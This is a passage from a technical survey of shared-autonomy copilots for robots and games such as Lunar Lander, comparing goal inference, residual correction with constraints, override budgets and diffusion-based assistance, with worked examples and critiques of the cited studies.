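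Hindsight optimisation approximates the exact solution, which would have to plan for every way future inputs might change the belief and is intractable when states and actions are continuous. It calculates as if the goal will become known straight after the next action, so it assigns no value to an action whose only benefit is to reveal the goal. Javdani and colleagues think this suits shared control, since the user keeps supplying information anyway. They also cite evidence that people find it frustrating when a machine treats them as a source of answers.

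The first study compared hindsight optimisation with blending, a predict-then-act method that mixes the user's command with the robot's command for the most likely goal. The robot's command gets more weight as its confidence in that goal grows. Ten people with experience in robotics used joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup with a robot arm. Hindsight optimisation was faster ($p=0.006$) and took less joystick movement ($p=0.021$), but people felt more in control with blending ($p=0.007$). They also tended to prefer blending, though not significantly. One participant disliked feeling that the faster system had "a mind of its own".

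The second study was harder and closer to real use. Participants used a joystick to line up a fork, held by a robot arm, with one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled two directions of movement at a time, and a button switched between pairs. Of the 23 people recruited, one could not follow the instructions and was left out. Hindsight optimisation had a higher success rate than blending ($p=0.0498$) or unaided control ($p=0.021$), and was faster than both. This time people liked it better than blending ($p=0.012$) and ranked it higher ($p=0.006$). Eight of the 22 participants never needed the button.

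Blending did badly because it was idle so much. Its predictor's confidence was below the threshold for assisting 69% of the time, and took an average of 29.4 seconds to first reach it. The hard part of the task came at the start, when the fork had to be turned to point downwards. Although this movement is the same for every bite, blending left it to the user and helped only with the easy part that followed.

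Full autonomy was faster still, but it chose the bite itself, and one user complained that it ignored "the marshmallow I wanted". Hindsight optimisation had a related flaw when the camera misjudged the position of a bite. The bite was on the robot's list of possible bites but in the wrong place, so the robot kept pulling the fork back to that spot while the user tried to correct it.

### Which way of decoding works better

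Reddy and colleagues compared implicit decoding with two methods that use a list of goals. They ran all three in Lunar Lander with the laggy pilot and varied the tolerance.

| Method | What it needs | How it reads the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit decoding | Reward from practice with hidden goals | The current input goes straight into the copilot's network |
| Supervised prediction | A list of goals and recordings of the pilot | A recurrent network predicts the goal from the inputs and states so far |
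| Bayesian inference | A list of goals and a roughly correct pilot model | Bayes' rule picks out the likeliest goal |

Both methods with a list beat implicit decoding, and Bayesian inference did best. The paper plots the success rates without printing them, and the size of the benefit depended on the tolerance. Reddy and colleagues recommend Bayesian inference if the designer has an approximately correct model of the pilot, and supervised prediction if the goals are known but the pilot's behaviour is not. That leaves implicit decoding for goals that nobody can list. (Some recent systems ask a foundation model to propose the list.)

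The choice of pilot favoured Bayesian inference. The laggy pilot plays almost perfectly but reacts late, so a model that assumes near-perfect play fits it well. People make stranger mistakes. Both methods with a list also used the pilot's past inputs, while implicit decoding used only the current one, so we can't tell how much of the advantage came from the list and how much from the past inputs. I'd trust the ranking for pilots who aim well and react late, but I wouldn't assume it holds for anyone else.

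### Learning the belief and the assistance together

In all these methods, the designer decides how the copilot forms its belief about the human's goal before the copilot learns or calculates how to help. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (January 2026) introduced BRACE (Bayesian Reinforcement Assistance with Context Encoding), which trains the belief and the assistance together.

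BRACE updates a belief over a list of goals with Bayes' rule and a noisily rational pilot model. The model compares the direction and strength of each input with the best input for each goal. A neural network then takes in the belief, the state and the nearby obstacles, and sets a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The action is a mixture:

$$a=(1-\gamma)\,a^h+\gamma\,w$$

Here $w$ is the command of an *expert policy*, a separate program that can already reach the goals. During training, the researchers used the reward for good control to adjust the belief model as well as $\gamma$, because a belief that is accurate on average can still be wrong at the moments that matter. In early trials, the copilot sometimes reduced its help in narrow passages or helped too much before the goal was clear.

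The researchers first fitted the belief model to 1,968 recorded cursor movements with known goals. On movements held back for testing, it identified the goal 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path and 91.2% after half.

Twelve people then used a game controller to move a cursor to targets among obstacles. The comparison included the 2018 method and IDA, a copilot that takes over only when its own action scores higher than the pilot's. In another condition, people set the level of assistance themselves.

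| Condition | Success | Time | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 72.1% | 8.44 s | 0.43 |
| Level set by the user | 86.8% | 4.50 s | 0.82 |
| 2018 method | 89.8% | 5.62 s | 0.75 |
| IDA | 92.5% | 5.07 s | 0.63 |
| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.30 s | 0.89 |

The paper's headline gains are relative, so its 36.3% improvement in success over no assistance is a rise of 26.2 percentage points. The abstract also reports an 87% improvement in path efficiency over no assistance, but the figures in the table give 107%.

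BRACE also did best in a simulated task with a robot arm, three similar-looking bins and a simulated human. It succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 74% for the 2018 method and 68% for IDA.

Joint training worked better than freezing the pretrained belief model. Success was 81.5% with the frozen model, 90.7% with joint training from scratch, and 94.9% with joint training that started from the pretrained model. In another test, replacing the belief with equal probabilities for all goals raised the average time from 3.12 to 3.96 seconds. The average was 4.13 seconds with the frozen belief. If both tests used the same task, which the paper doesn't make clear, the frozen belief was slightly worse than equal probabilities.

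Using the whole belief, and not just the most likely goal, helped more as uncertainty grew. In a maze with 15 possible goals, it improved success by 1.1% when uncertainty was low and by 4.3% when uncertainty was high, and by 13.1% in the scenarios with multiple targets.

BRACE and hindsight optimisation differ in how they assist at the start. BRACE gives little help while the goal is unclear, and in the cursor study $\gamma$ averaged 0.28 at first and rose to 0.74. The paper offers a proof that the best level of assistance falls as uncertainty rises, but the proof assumes that extra assistance helps more with the true goal than with the average goal. That assumption fails for turning the fork downwards, which helps equally with every bite, and blending was so unhelpful there because it held back. Low assistance under uncertainty makes sense for a cursor with targets on different sides, but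 not as a general rule.

Unlike the 2018 method, BRACE also needs a list of goals and an expert that can reach them. It worked quite well even with a poor expert, succeeding 90.5% of the time with one that succeeded only 63.1% of the time alone.

### Inferring the rest of a partly stated goal

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong studied a related problem in *Goal completion*, a series of posts about an AI that starts with part of a goal and must infer the rest from human behaviour. His example is a rocket that must travel along a line and stop at a space station. On each turn, the AI picks an acceleration from −3 to 3. It is told that it must stop at the station and that it loses 1 point every turn.

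The copilot's stated goal omits the penalties for harming the passenger. An acceleration of 2 in either direction is uncomfortable for the passenger and carries an additional penalty of 10 points, and an acceleration of 3 kills the passenger and carries a penalty of 1,000. Given only the stated goal, the copilot would accelerate as hard as possible. But it also has recordings of human pilots, who accelerate by 1 for about half the trip and brake by 1 for the rest, because two turns at 1 lose only 2 points, compared with 11 for one turn at 2.

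These recordings are informative because the stated part of the goal includes saving time. The pilots give up time, so the AI can infer that they are avoiding something. Armstrong also put dice in the windshield that fall off if the rocket overshoots the station. No pilot ever loses the dice, but overshooting wastes time anyway, so the recordings don't show whether the pilots care about the dice. Behaviour is evidence of a hidden preference only where acting on that preference means doing worse on the known goal.

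Even then, the recordings show that pilots avoid 2 and 3 but not how much worse 3 is, because any large enough penalties would produce the same flights. The recordings also cover only a narrow subset of the possible states, as *Goal completion* notes. Armstrong's remedy is to tell the AI more of the goal. For example, actuaries may already have worked out how injury trades off against death. Stating the trade-off also keeps the AI from reading too much into inconsistent behaviour. In another example from *Goal completion*, designers tell the AI to price a human life at $5.8 million, so it can dismiss small departures from that price as noise.

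The stated part of the rocket's goal resembles a copilot's general reward. But Armstrong's AI flies alone afterwards, so any part of the goal it fails to infer stays missing.

### Mistakes that look like preferences

In a second version of the rocket example, accelerations go only up to 2, and the controls are noisy, so that 5% of the time an acceleration comes out one unit too weak. The pilot could stop by braking once at −2, but the rocket instead brakes twice at −1. The pilot may dislike hard braking, or may have chosen −2 and had it weakened by the noise. The probability of seeing −1 twice is $0.95\times0.95\approx0.90$ in the first case and $0.05\times0.95\approx0.05$ in the second, a ratio of 19 to 1. A second flight like this would raise the ratio to 361 to 1. The AI can therefore separate random noise from preference fairly quickly, unless it starts with a strong bias towards simple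 explanations, which would count against the extra preference.

Other mistakes are harder to identify. With noisy controls, a pilot should brake early in case some of the braking fails. Armstrong imagines a pilot who keeps accelerating instead. This pilot may not want to dock, may have made a slip, or may be overconfident and planning as if the controls were perfect. Later behaviour helps to tell these apart, because a pilot who slipped will try to undo the mistake on the next turn, while an overconfident pilot will carry on and then scramble near the station. The scramble could look like a taste for odd manoeuvres, but the overconfident pilot skips them on lucky flights that arrive perfectly, which suggests they are not part of the goal. Armstrong admits it is unclear what the AI should conclude about an overconfident pilot who has learned habits that compensate for the overconfidence.

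People can often infer a person's goal from a failed attempt to reach it. MIT's *Building machines that better understand human goals* describes a toddler who watches a man fail to put books into a closed cabinet, works out what he wants and opens the doors. It also reports on an algorithm designed to infer goals in such cases by allowing for mistaken actions and plans.

Ambiguity about the goal is less dangerous for a copilot than systematic error. Suppose both landing sites lie to the left of the lander, so the pilot presses left with probability 0.8 under either goal. The copilot's belief in each goal stays at 0.5 however often the pilot presses left. A copilot that averages over goals can still fly left and keep the craft upright until the paths to the two sites divide. At that point it helps less, but it isn't confident in the wrong goal.

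Now put the sites back on opposite sides, and suppose that the pilot wants the right one but has a habit of steering too far left. The pilot presses left 60% of the time, while the copilot's model expects 30%. After 100 presses, 60 left and 40 right, the odds are

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.3}\right)^{60}\left(\frac{0.2}{0.7}\right)^{40}\approx 6{,}200$$

to 1 in favour of the left site, which is the wrong one. More data only makes this worse, because on average each press moves the belief further in the wrong direction. The turning point is about 56% left presses. Averaging over goals no longer protects the pilot, since almost all the weight is on one goal.

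A copilot that had practised with this pilot would do better, because it would have learned that the pilot presses left with probability 0.8 when aiming for the left site and 0.6 when aiming for the right. One left press would then raise its belief in the left site only to 0.57. This is the best argument for learning what the inputs mean instead of assuming it. But a network without memory can't combine the weak evidence from a hundred such presses, and what the copilot learns applies only to pilots with the same habit.

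Assistance can also change what an input means. In the grasping study, some users let the robot do most of the movement and used the joystick only to correct it, while others kept pushing against it. The model assumed that everyone steered as if the robot were doing nothing. It also left the goal probabilities unchanged when the user gave no input, although a user who stays off the joystick while the robot moves may well approve of where it is going.

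In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong show that behaviour alone cannot determine both what people want and how they pursue it, so watching the pilot for longer does not solve the general problem. A pilot who always lands on the left may want the left-hand site and fly well, or may want the right-hand site and always do the opposite of what would get them there. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't settle which is true, because some wrong explanations are also simple, and acting on them can be very bad for the person. Inferring the goal therefore also requires an assumption about people that observation can't supply.

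The 2018 copilot's assumption comes from the feedback reward. When someone presses a button to report success, the designer treats that report as the truth about the goal, so the copilot no longer has to infer everything from the person's steering.

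## Correcting the human only to keep shared constraints

Schaff and Walter dropped the feedback reward, so their copilot doesn't need anyone to report success. It learns to enforce constraints that apply whatever the pilot's goal, and it should change the pilot's commands only as much as those constraints require. Their example is a driver, who has to obey traffic laws and avoid collisions on the way to any destination. If the driver picks a new destination halfway, or decides to pull into a parking space, the copilot's task stays the same.

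This copilot doesn't estimate the pilot's goal, so it can't become confident in the wrong one. But the pilot has to do all the steering that depends on the goal.

### Adding to the pilot's command

Schaff and Walter's copilot adds a correction, called the *residual*, to whatever the pilot commands:

$$a=a^h+a^r$$

The copilot's policy $\pi_r(s,a^h)$ chooses the residual $a^r$ from the state and the pilot's command. The idea comes from *residual policy learning*, in which a network learns to correct an existing controller that is decent but not good enough. Here a person takes the place of the controller. Adding the residual to the command also works with a joystick, which the 2018 rule can't handle.

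A command in Lunar Lander has two numbers, the main engine's power, from 0 to 1, and the sideways thrust, from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). In a made-up example, the lander is falling fast and will crash unless the main engine runs at 0.7 or more. The pilot commands (0.2, −0.5), a little braking and a moderate push to the left.

| Residual | Size | Command sent to the engines | What happens |
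|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0.2, −0.5) | The lander crashes |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.50 | (0.7, −0.5) | It brakes and keeps going left |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | (0.7, 0) | It brakes, but the push to the left is gone |

The size is the length of the residual, so the last one has size $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2}\approx0.71$. The last two residuals both prevent the crash. A copilot that prefers small corrections picks (0.5, 0), which leaves the pilot's steering alone, even though the copilot has no information about why the pilot wants to go left.

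### The constraint and its price

The training problem is to make the average residual as small as possible while keeping the general reward above a threshold $d$:

$$\min_{\pi_r}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\|a^r\|\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi_r)>d$$

$$J(\pi_r)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t R_{\text{general}}(s_t,\,a^h_t+a^r_t)\right]$$

In Lunar Lander, the general reward penalizes crashing, unlike in the 2018 version. It also penalizes leaving the screen and adds a small penalty for using fuel. A further term encourages slow, upright flight.

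The size term is meant to stop the copilot from satisfying a rule against collisions by keeping the vehicle still. Cancelling everything the pilot does takes large residuals, which the term penalizes.

To solve a problem with a constraint, the researchers turn the constraint into a price. The result is called the *Lagrangian*:

$$\min_{\pi_r}\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[\|a^r\|\big]+\lambda\,\big(d-J(\pi_r)\big)\Big\}$$

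The *multiplier* $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each missing point of general reward, relative to the penalty for interfering. Suppose that a crash loses 100 points, the threshold $d$ is −10, and the copilot can behave in three ways. The last three columns give the total inside the braces, and the lowest total in each column is best.

| Copilot's behaviour | Average residual | General reward $J$ | Total at $\lambda=0$ | At $\lambda=0.01$ | At $\lambda=0.2$ |
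|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never interferes | 0 | −50 | 0 | 0.40 | 8.0 |
| Brakes when necessary | 0.2 | −8 | 0.2 | 0.18 | −0.2 |
| Cancels everything and hovers | 0.9 | −2 | 0.9 | 0.82 | −0.7 |

At $\lambda=0$, interfering is penalized and crashing is not, so the copilot does nothing, half the flights crash, and the general reward is 40 points below the threshold. Training raises $\lambda$ whenever the reward falls short, and by more when the shortfall is larger. Once $\lambda$ reaches 0.01, braking has the lowest total. If $\lambda$ overshoots to 0.2, hovering has the lowest total, but its reward is 8 points above the threshold, so training lowers $\lambda$ until braking has the lowest total again. Training updates the copilot's network and $\lambda$ together in small steps, and ideally they settle on the smallest corrections that satisfy the constraint. Without the size term, the copilot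 would choose hovering, because its general reward of −2 is the best of the three.

The constraint applies to an average, though. If the only penalty is 100 points for a crash, a threshold of −10 allows one flight in ten to crash (ignoring the discount factor). The constraint therefore limits only the average crash rate with the pilots used in practice. That may be fine for a game, but anyone who calls it a safety constraint on a real aircraft should make clear that it doesn't rule out crashes.

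The size of a residual is also only a rough measure of how much the copilot interferes. A small push just above the ground can make the lander miss the flags, while a large one at the top of the screen may do the pilot no harm. The designer has to choose the threshold $d$ before training, which builds it into the network. With the 2018 rule, by contrast, a pilot who wants more help can lower the tolerance $\alpha$ after training. Tan and colleagues object that choosing $d$ requires a deep understanding of both the task and the user.

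### The same copilot in two games

Training the copilot took 100 million steps, or more than three weeks of non-stop play at 50 steps a second, so simulated pilots that imitated nine novices flew instead of people. The novices had been trying to land between the flags, so that goal still influenced training after it was removed from the copilot's reward. The copilot might therefore have learned habits that help only with landing.

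Schaff and Walter checked this with a second game, Lunar Reacher, in which the pilot has to fly the same lander to a floating target. The target can be in a top corner of the screen, and getting there takes manoeuvres that the copilot never met in training. They used the same copilot in both games, without adjusting it to the game or the player. Their released code also loads one trained copilot, and a switch changes only which game the person plays.

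Sixteen men took part, with an average age of 26. Each played both games with two copilots, labelled A and B. One was the trained copilot, and the other was a placebo that always added zero, so the player was flying alone. The researchers didn't tell the players which was which, and randomized the order of the games and the copilots. Players practised for 10 to 20 episodes alone and 10 to 20 with the copilot, then played 20 episodes that counted.

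In Lunar Lander, assisted players succeeded 90% of the time on average. The paper plots the unaided rates without printing them, but the gain can be estimated from the researchers' separate tests of each player. The weakest result had a p-value of about 0.00001. With 20 episodes in each condition, that means every player gained at least roughly 60 percentage points. In Lunar Reacher, the weakest p-value was 0.004, which corresponds to a gain of roughly 40 points. Crashes also fell in both games.

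A copilot with no information about the flags can raise success this much because people mostly fail by crashing. They can see where to go, and they get there if the copilot keeps them in the air. The same copilot would have helped little in a game where people flew well but misjudged the destination.

Players also rated each copilot on a five-point scale. In Lunar Lander, they rated the trained one more helpful, trustworthy, responsive and consistent than the placebo, and better at collaborating. In a direct comparison, every player said the trained copilot made the task easier, was easier to learn and was more helpful, and that they preferred it and trusted it more. In Lunar Reacher, players unanimously favoured the trained copilot on ease, helpfulness and trust, and the difference in consistency was weaker ($p=0.03$).

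The rating for consistency is odd, because a copilot that always adds zero is perfectly consistent. The researchers suggest that the players didn't know the lander's physics well. If so, they may have blamed the placebo for the way the craft drifted and fell, and rated the flight more than the copilot. The placebo still improves on the 2018 study, in which people knew when they had help. But the players must soon have realized when the copilot was helping, since a gain of 60 points is hard to miss.

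Reviewers for the robotics conference that published Schaff and Walter called this comparison weak because the only alternative to the copilot was no help. One reviewer wanted to see a copilot that helped at random moments and a second copilot that helped at exactly the wrong moments, which would show whether the timing of the corrections matters. A plain stabilizing program that levels the craft and slows its fall would be a harder test still, and the study doesn't rule out that such a program would do nearly as well as the copilot.

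The reviewers also thought the paper's claims were too strong. The copilot generalizes to a new game partly because the human does everything specific to that game. The copilot never builds a model of the physics, but it practises in a simulator that contains one, so it might not work on a machine that behaves differently.

### Why 90% doesn't beat the 2018 result

The assisted players in the 2018 study succeeded between 30% and 80% of the time. Schaff and Walter point out that their own players did better, even though the 2018 copilot had the task's reward and was fine-tuned separately for each person. They also warn that the comparison isn't strict, because their players had continuous control of the engines while the 2018 players could only switch them on and off, and because only the 2018 game had the toughened legs.

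The legs should have helped the 2018 players. Continuous control may have helped the 2020 players, because a joystick allows gentle corrections that a key does not, but it also gives novices more ways to make mistakes. The two studies also used different players. It is therefore impossible to tell from these numbers how much of the difference comes from the copilots. Measuring that would require the same players to use both copilots in the same game.

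### A simulated drone

In the third study, pilots had to fly a simulated quadrotor to a floating red sphere. They controlled the total thrust and the twisting force around each of the three axes, while the simulator added small random pushes to imitate gusts of wind. This task is much harder than the 2018 quadrotor task, in which pilots pressed keys for commands such as "move left" or "hover" that the drone carried out automatically. The researchers recruited 16 people, 14 men and two women, and again used the placebo.

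Seven of the 16 people succeeded significantly more often with the copilot, and 11 crashed significantly less often. With 16 separate tests at the 0.05 level, chance alone would produce about one significant result, so the copilot clearly helped. But as in 2018, it helped more people to stay in the air than to reach the sphere. People often said that the copilot overrode their commands in order to steady the drone, and more of their flights ran out of time.

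Participants still rated the copilot above the placebo for helpfulness ($p=0.0005$), trustworthiness ($p=0.01$) and collaboration ($p=0.0004$). The paper reports no such result for responsiveness, although the copilot had done well on that measure in Lunar Lander.

The paper lists the sphere's position among the 15 numbers that describe the drone's state, but doesn't explain whether the copilot received it. The general reward gave the copilot nothing for reaching the sphere, so the copilot had little reason to use the position. Even so, the drone study is weaker evidence than Lunar Lander that a copilot can help without any information about the goal.

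### Limiting the copilot instead

A designer can also turn the problem round. Schaff and Walter fix how well the flight must go and minimize the interference. Tan and colleagues fix how much interference the pilot will accept and make the flight go as well as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t I_t\right]\le c$$

Here $I_t$ is 1 if the copilot overrides the pilot at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, so $c$ limits the number of overrides in an episode.

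The two versions lead to different behavior when a pilot is so poor that no copilot can both prevent crashes and interfere little. Under Schaff and Walter's objective, the copilot then takes more control away from the pilot, while under Tan and colleagues' objective it allows more crashes. The first makes sense for a drone over a crowd, while the second suits a disabled person playing a video game, one of the uses Tan and colleagues have in mind, where losing a life in the game matters less than playing it oneself. Tan and colleagues' reward $r_t$ also includes the bonus for landing at the target, so they limit the copilot's interference without removing the goal from its reward.

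They also measure interference differently. Counting corrections treats a slight adjustment and a complete reversal as equally bad, which is reasonable for keys but less so for a joystick, where nearly every correction changes the command by some amount. Measuring the length of the residual works for a joystick, but it allows a copilot to interfere a little at every step.

A fixed penalty for each override is one way to enforce the limit, and a strict *budget* is another. With a budget, the copilot may override the pilot, say, 50 times in an episode, and after that the pilot's commands always go through. The copilot's input includes the number of overrides left, so it can learn to save some for the landing. In Lunar Lander, the budget did about as well as the 2018 rule for three of the four simulated pilots. It did very badly with the laggy pilot, because that pilot's flights last much longer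 and need more corrections than the budget allows.

Tan and colleagues also adjust the penalty automatically, much as Schaff and Walter do with their multiplier. The user sets an acceptable rate of overrides. With a rate of 0.1, each override raises the penalty by 0.9 units and each step without one lowers it by 0.1, so the penalty holds steady when the copilot overrides one step in ten. The paper presents the rate as a setting anyone can understand, equivalent to asking not to lose control more than 10% of the time.

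But in the experiments, the copilot tended to override the pilot often even with the rate set to 0, 0.1 or 0.2, because it still intervened wherever the benefit exceeded the penalty. The paper concedes that the method can't serve users who want very few interventions. These users are the most likely to choose a low rate, and they would wrongly expect it to keep interventions rare.

More encouragingly, penalizing each override seems to concentrate the copilot's interventions where they matter. With the sensor pilot, a copilot trained with a fixed penalty intervened more when the lander was falling fast or tilting steeply, and less at the very start and just before touchdown. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the fixed penalty gave a nearly optimal score with overrides on only 21% of steps.

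### From simulation to a real robot arm

Schaff and Walter left testing on real robots to future work and suggested that their method might also suit manipulation. Sha and colleagues tried both in March 2026. In their system, a person moves a small teacher arm by hand and a full-sized robot arm follows. The copilot adds a residual to the position, rotation and grip that the person commands.

The researchers recorded less than five minutes of a person operating the real robot arm, then used the recording to build a simulated operator and tune the simulator. They trained the copilot entirely in simulation and moved it to the real robot without further training.

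In the first of three tasks, the person picks up a gear, slides it onto its shaft and meshes it with its neighbours. In the second, they thread a large nut onto a bolt and tighten it by at least half a turn. In the third, they pick up a peg and push it to the bottom of its hole. Dropping the part or pressing too hard counts as failure.

The reward has a general part and a success part:

| Part | Term | Weight |
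|---|---|---|
| General | Penalty for failing or running out of time | 50 |
| General | Penalty for tilting the gripper | 1.0 |
| General | Penalty for contact force | 0.2 |
| General | Penalty for the size of the residual | 0.1 |
| General | Penalty for abrupt changes in the residual | 0.1 |
| General | Bonus for holding the part in line with its target | 0.05 |
| Success | One-off bonus for completing the task | 30 |

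This reward depends on a specific goal. For the gear and the peg, the simulator gives the success bonus when the part comes within 2.5 millimetres of a set final position, and for the nut it also requires the half turn. Even the alignment bonus, which the paper classes as general, depends on where the part has to go. So the 2026 copilot keeps Schaff and Walter's residual but doesn't remove the goal as they did. It doesn't use their constraint either. The penalty on a large residual has a fixed weight of 0.1, so the balance between helping and interfering depends on weights that the designers chose by hand.

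Each experiment had only one possible goal, although the paper describes the person's goal as hidden from the copilot. Participants were instructed to make coarse movements and told that the copilot would complete the insertion once the robot was near the hole. They mostly supplied the order and timing of the steps. For example, the copilot steadied the gripper above the peg, and the person decided when to grasp it.

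Sixteen male students aged 20 to 30 took part, and each did one task. Twelve beginners worked on the gear or the peg, and four experienced operators worked on the nut. They alternated between direct control and the copilot for 10 trials per method with the gear, eight with the peg and five with the nut. With the copilot, success rates rose in all three tasks, by up to 30% for the nut, and completion times generally fell. Participants also reported a lower workload and greater satisfaction with the copilot. But they knew which method they were using, so their expectations may have influenced these ratings, a risk that the placebo reduced in 2020.

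The paper shows most of its averages only as plots, but Sha and colleagues' project page gives figures for side-by-side comparisons of the same person with and without help. With help, success with the nut rose from 40% to 100%, and the average time fell from 16.4 to 10.9 seconds for the gear and from 26.0 to 18.1 seconds for the peg. These comparisons are illustrations and may not be typical. With five trials per method, a rise from 40% to 100% would mean five successes instead of two.

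In 1,000 simulated trials, the copilot raised the share of the task that the operator completed from 16% to 81% for the nut, from 85% to 99% for the peg and from 87% to 100% for the gear. It helped most with the nut because the operator has to keep the nut in line with the bolt while turning it, which is hard to do through a remote-controlled arm.

The assisted movements were also better training data. The researchers trained one program on successful gear trials that people had completed with the copilot, and another on the same number completed alone. The first program grasped the gear in 19 of 20 attempts and inserted it in nine, while the second grasped it in six and never inserted it. People working alone succeed through large corrections and accidental contacts, and such varied movements are harder for a program to learn from.

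In another test, the researchers trained a program on 2,000 successful simulated runs with the copilot, then ran it with no operator or copilot. It succeeded 99% of the time on the gear and peg tasks and 61% of the time on the nut task. A program could therefore learn the person's contribution to these tasks from recordings, which is not true of Lunar Lander with hidden flags. This limits what the earlier result shows about copilots meant to serve a hidden goal.

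## Copying skilled behaviour without seeing the goal

The 2018 copilot and Schaff and Walter's copilot both learn by trial and error, so they need a reward and a pilot to practise with. If a simulated pilot makes different mistakes from real people, the copilot learns to correct the wrong ones. *To the Noise and Back* (Yoneda, Sun and colleagues, 2023) avoids both requirements by training a copilot on recordings of skilled operators. The researchers first delete the goal from each recording.

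A recording pairs each state with the action that the expert took. Without the position of the flags, it no longer explains why an expert steered left, but it still contains the fact that an expert did so in that state. Over many flights, the copilot can learn the mixture

$$p_{\text{demo}}(a\mid s)=\sum_g p(g\mid s)\,\pi_e(a\mid s,g)$$

Here $\pi_e$ is the experts' policy, and $p(g\mid s)$ is how often experts in state $s$ were heading for goal $g$. When the lander is low and falling fast, experts brake whatever their goal, so their actions are similar. Higher up, some steer left and others right, so their actions form separate clusters. The designer doesn't have to work out what the goals have in common, because it shows up in the data.

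The method still needs a reward unless the experts are people. In the games, the experts were programs. Yoneda and colleagues trained them with a reward and with the goal visible, then recorded 10 million steps of successful flights per game.

### Diffusion models

A network that predicts one action would do badly when experts act differently in the same situation. If half steer left and half steer right, its best single prediction is straight ahead, which no expert chose. A *diffusion model*, the kind of model behind many image generators, can represent both choices.

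To train one, take a recorded action $a_0$ and add random noise to it at one of $K$ levels:

$$a_k=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,a_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon$$

The noise $\epsilon$ comes from a standard bell curve. The number $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from nearly 1 at the first level to nearly 0 at the last, so the action starts almost intact and ends as almost pure noise. A network receives the noisy action, the noise level and the state, and estimates the noise. Training minimises its squared error:

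$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(a_k,k,s)\|^2\right]$$

To generate a new action, the model starts from pure noise, estimates the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats until the noise level reaches zero. Each pass moves the action towards something an expert would do in that state. Different random starts end in different clusters.

An action generated this way is skilled but doesn't depend on what the pilot wants. Yoneda and colleagues' copilot therefore adds noise to the pilot's command up to level $k$, removes it with the trained model, and executes the result. The *noise ratio* $\rho=k/K$ sets how much noise the copilot adds. At 0, the pilot's command passes through unchanged, and at 1, the copilot ignores it.

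### What the noise ratio trades away

Take a made-up moment when experts heading for the left site steer at about −0.8 and those heading for the right site at about 0.8, equally often and with a standard deviation of 0.1. The pilot wants the left site but pushes the stick only to −0.3. A perfectly trained model would do the following, with the noise measured on the same scale as the command:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Chance that the result points left | Average steering when it does |
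|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −0.30 |
| 0.05 | nearly 100% | −0.40 |
| 0.1 | over 99% | −0.55 |
| 0.3 | 82% | −0.76 |
| 1 | 58% | −0.80 |
| Pure noise | 50% | −0.80 |

A little noise strengthens the pilot's weak push without changing its direction. At a noise level of 0.3, the result looks almost exactly like an expert's push, but nearly one draw in five matches an expert going the other way. Yoneda and colleagues call closeness to the pilot *fidelity* and closeness to the experts *conformity*.

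The same trade-off appeared in a test with two goals, one in each lower corner of an open space. The simulated pilot's target was always the left one. Alone, the pilot reached it in two of ten runs and ran out of time in the other eight. With a moderate noise ratio it nearly always succeeded, and with a ratio near 1 the runs split evenly between the corners.

Yoneda and colleagues also cite a formula that limits how much the executed action can differ from the pilot's. The formula comes from work on image editing and applies to a different form of diffusion from the one they use, so it supports the general pattern more than any exact limit.

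### Simulated pilots and people

With a noise ratio of 0.4, the copilot helped simulated pilots a great deal in Lunar Lander:

| Pilot | Success alone | Success with copilot | Crashes alone | Crashes with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 20.7% | 68.0% | 28.3% | 7.7% |
| Laggy | 21.3% | 75.0% | 76.7% | 9.7% |
| Does nothing | 0% | 27.0% | 100% | 19.0% |
| Expert | 77.7% | 78.7% | 12.3% | 8.0% |

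Flying out of bounds counts as a crash. With the pilot that does nothing, which serves as a control, the copilot had no information about the goal and landed at the right place 27% of the time. The laggy and noisy pilots had higher success rates, and much of that difference comes from their commands.

The copilot helped people less. Seventeen participants flew with and without it, not knowing which was which. Success in Lunar Lander rose from 1.8% to 32.4%, and crashes fell from 98.2% to 61.2%. In Lunar Reacher, success rose from 17.1% to 34.7%. The gains were statistically significant, but people still crashed in most of their Lunar Lander flights, although the same copilot had raised the laggy pilot's success rate to 75%. One possible reason is that novices get into states that experts never visit, where the model has no examples to copy. Yoneda and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch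 but think it isn't critical, since corrected actions tend to keep the craft near familiar states. That argument is more convincing for a handicapped expert than for a novice.

In another study, 14 people used a real robot arm to place a ring on one of two posts. Success rose from 89% to 100%, and the average attempt shortened from 209 to 144 steps.

The noise ratio is fixed for the whole flight, so a pilot who needs help only at touchdown gets the same level of help throughout. In a block-pushing task, a simulated expert succeeded 99.0% of the time alone and 94.7% with the copilot.

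### Stepping in only when every goal agrees

McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, added a test for whether the copilot should act at all. IDA stands for *interventional diffusion assistance*. A diffusion copilot proposes an action $a^c$, and IDA compares it with the pilot's action $a^h$ under every possible goal:

$$A(s,a^c,a^h)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\operatorname{sign}\big(Q_g(s,a^c)-Q_g(s,a^h)\big)$$

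$G$ is the set of possible goals, and $Q_g$ is the action value for an expert pursuing goal $g$. Each goal scores +1 if the copilot's action has the higher $Q_g$ and −1 if the pilot's does. The *copilot advantage* is the average of these scores, so it lies between −1 and 1. IDA executes the copilot's action only if the advantage is exactly 1, which means the action is better for every goal.

Suppose there are three landing sites, and the pilot steers left without braking while the copilot proposes to brake and go straight down:

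| Situation | Action | Left site | Middle site | Right site | Copilot advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High up | Pilot's | 10 | 6 | 2 | |
| | Copilot's | 7 | 8 | 5 | 1/3 |
| Low and falling fast | Pilot's | −80 | −85 | −90 | |
| | Copilot's | 20 | 25 | 15 | 1 |

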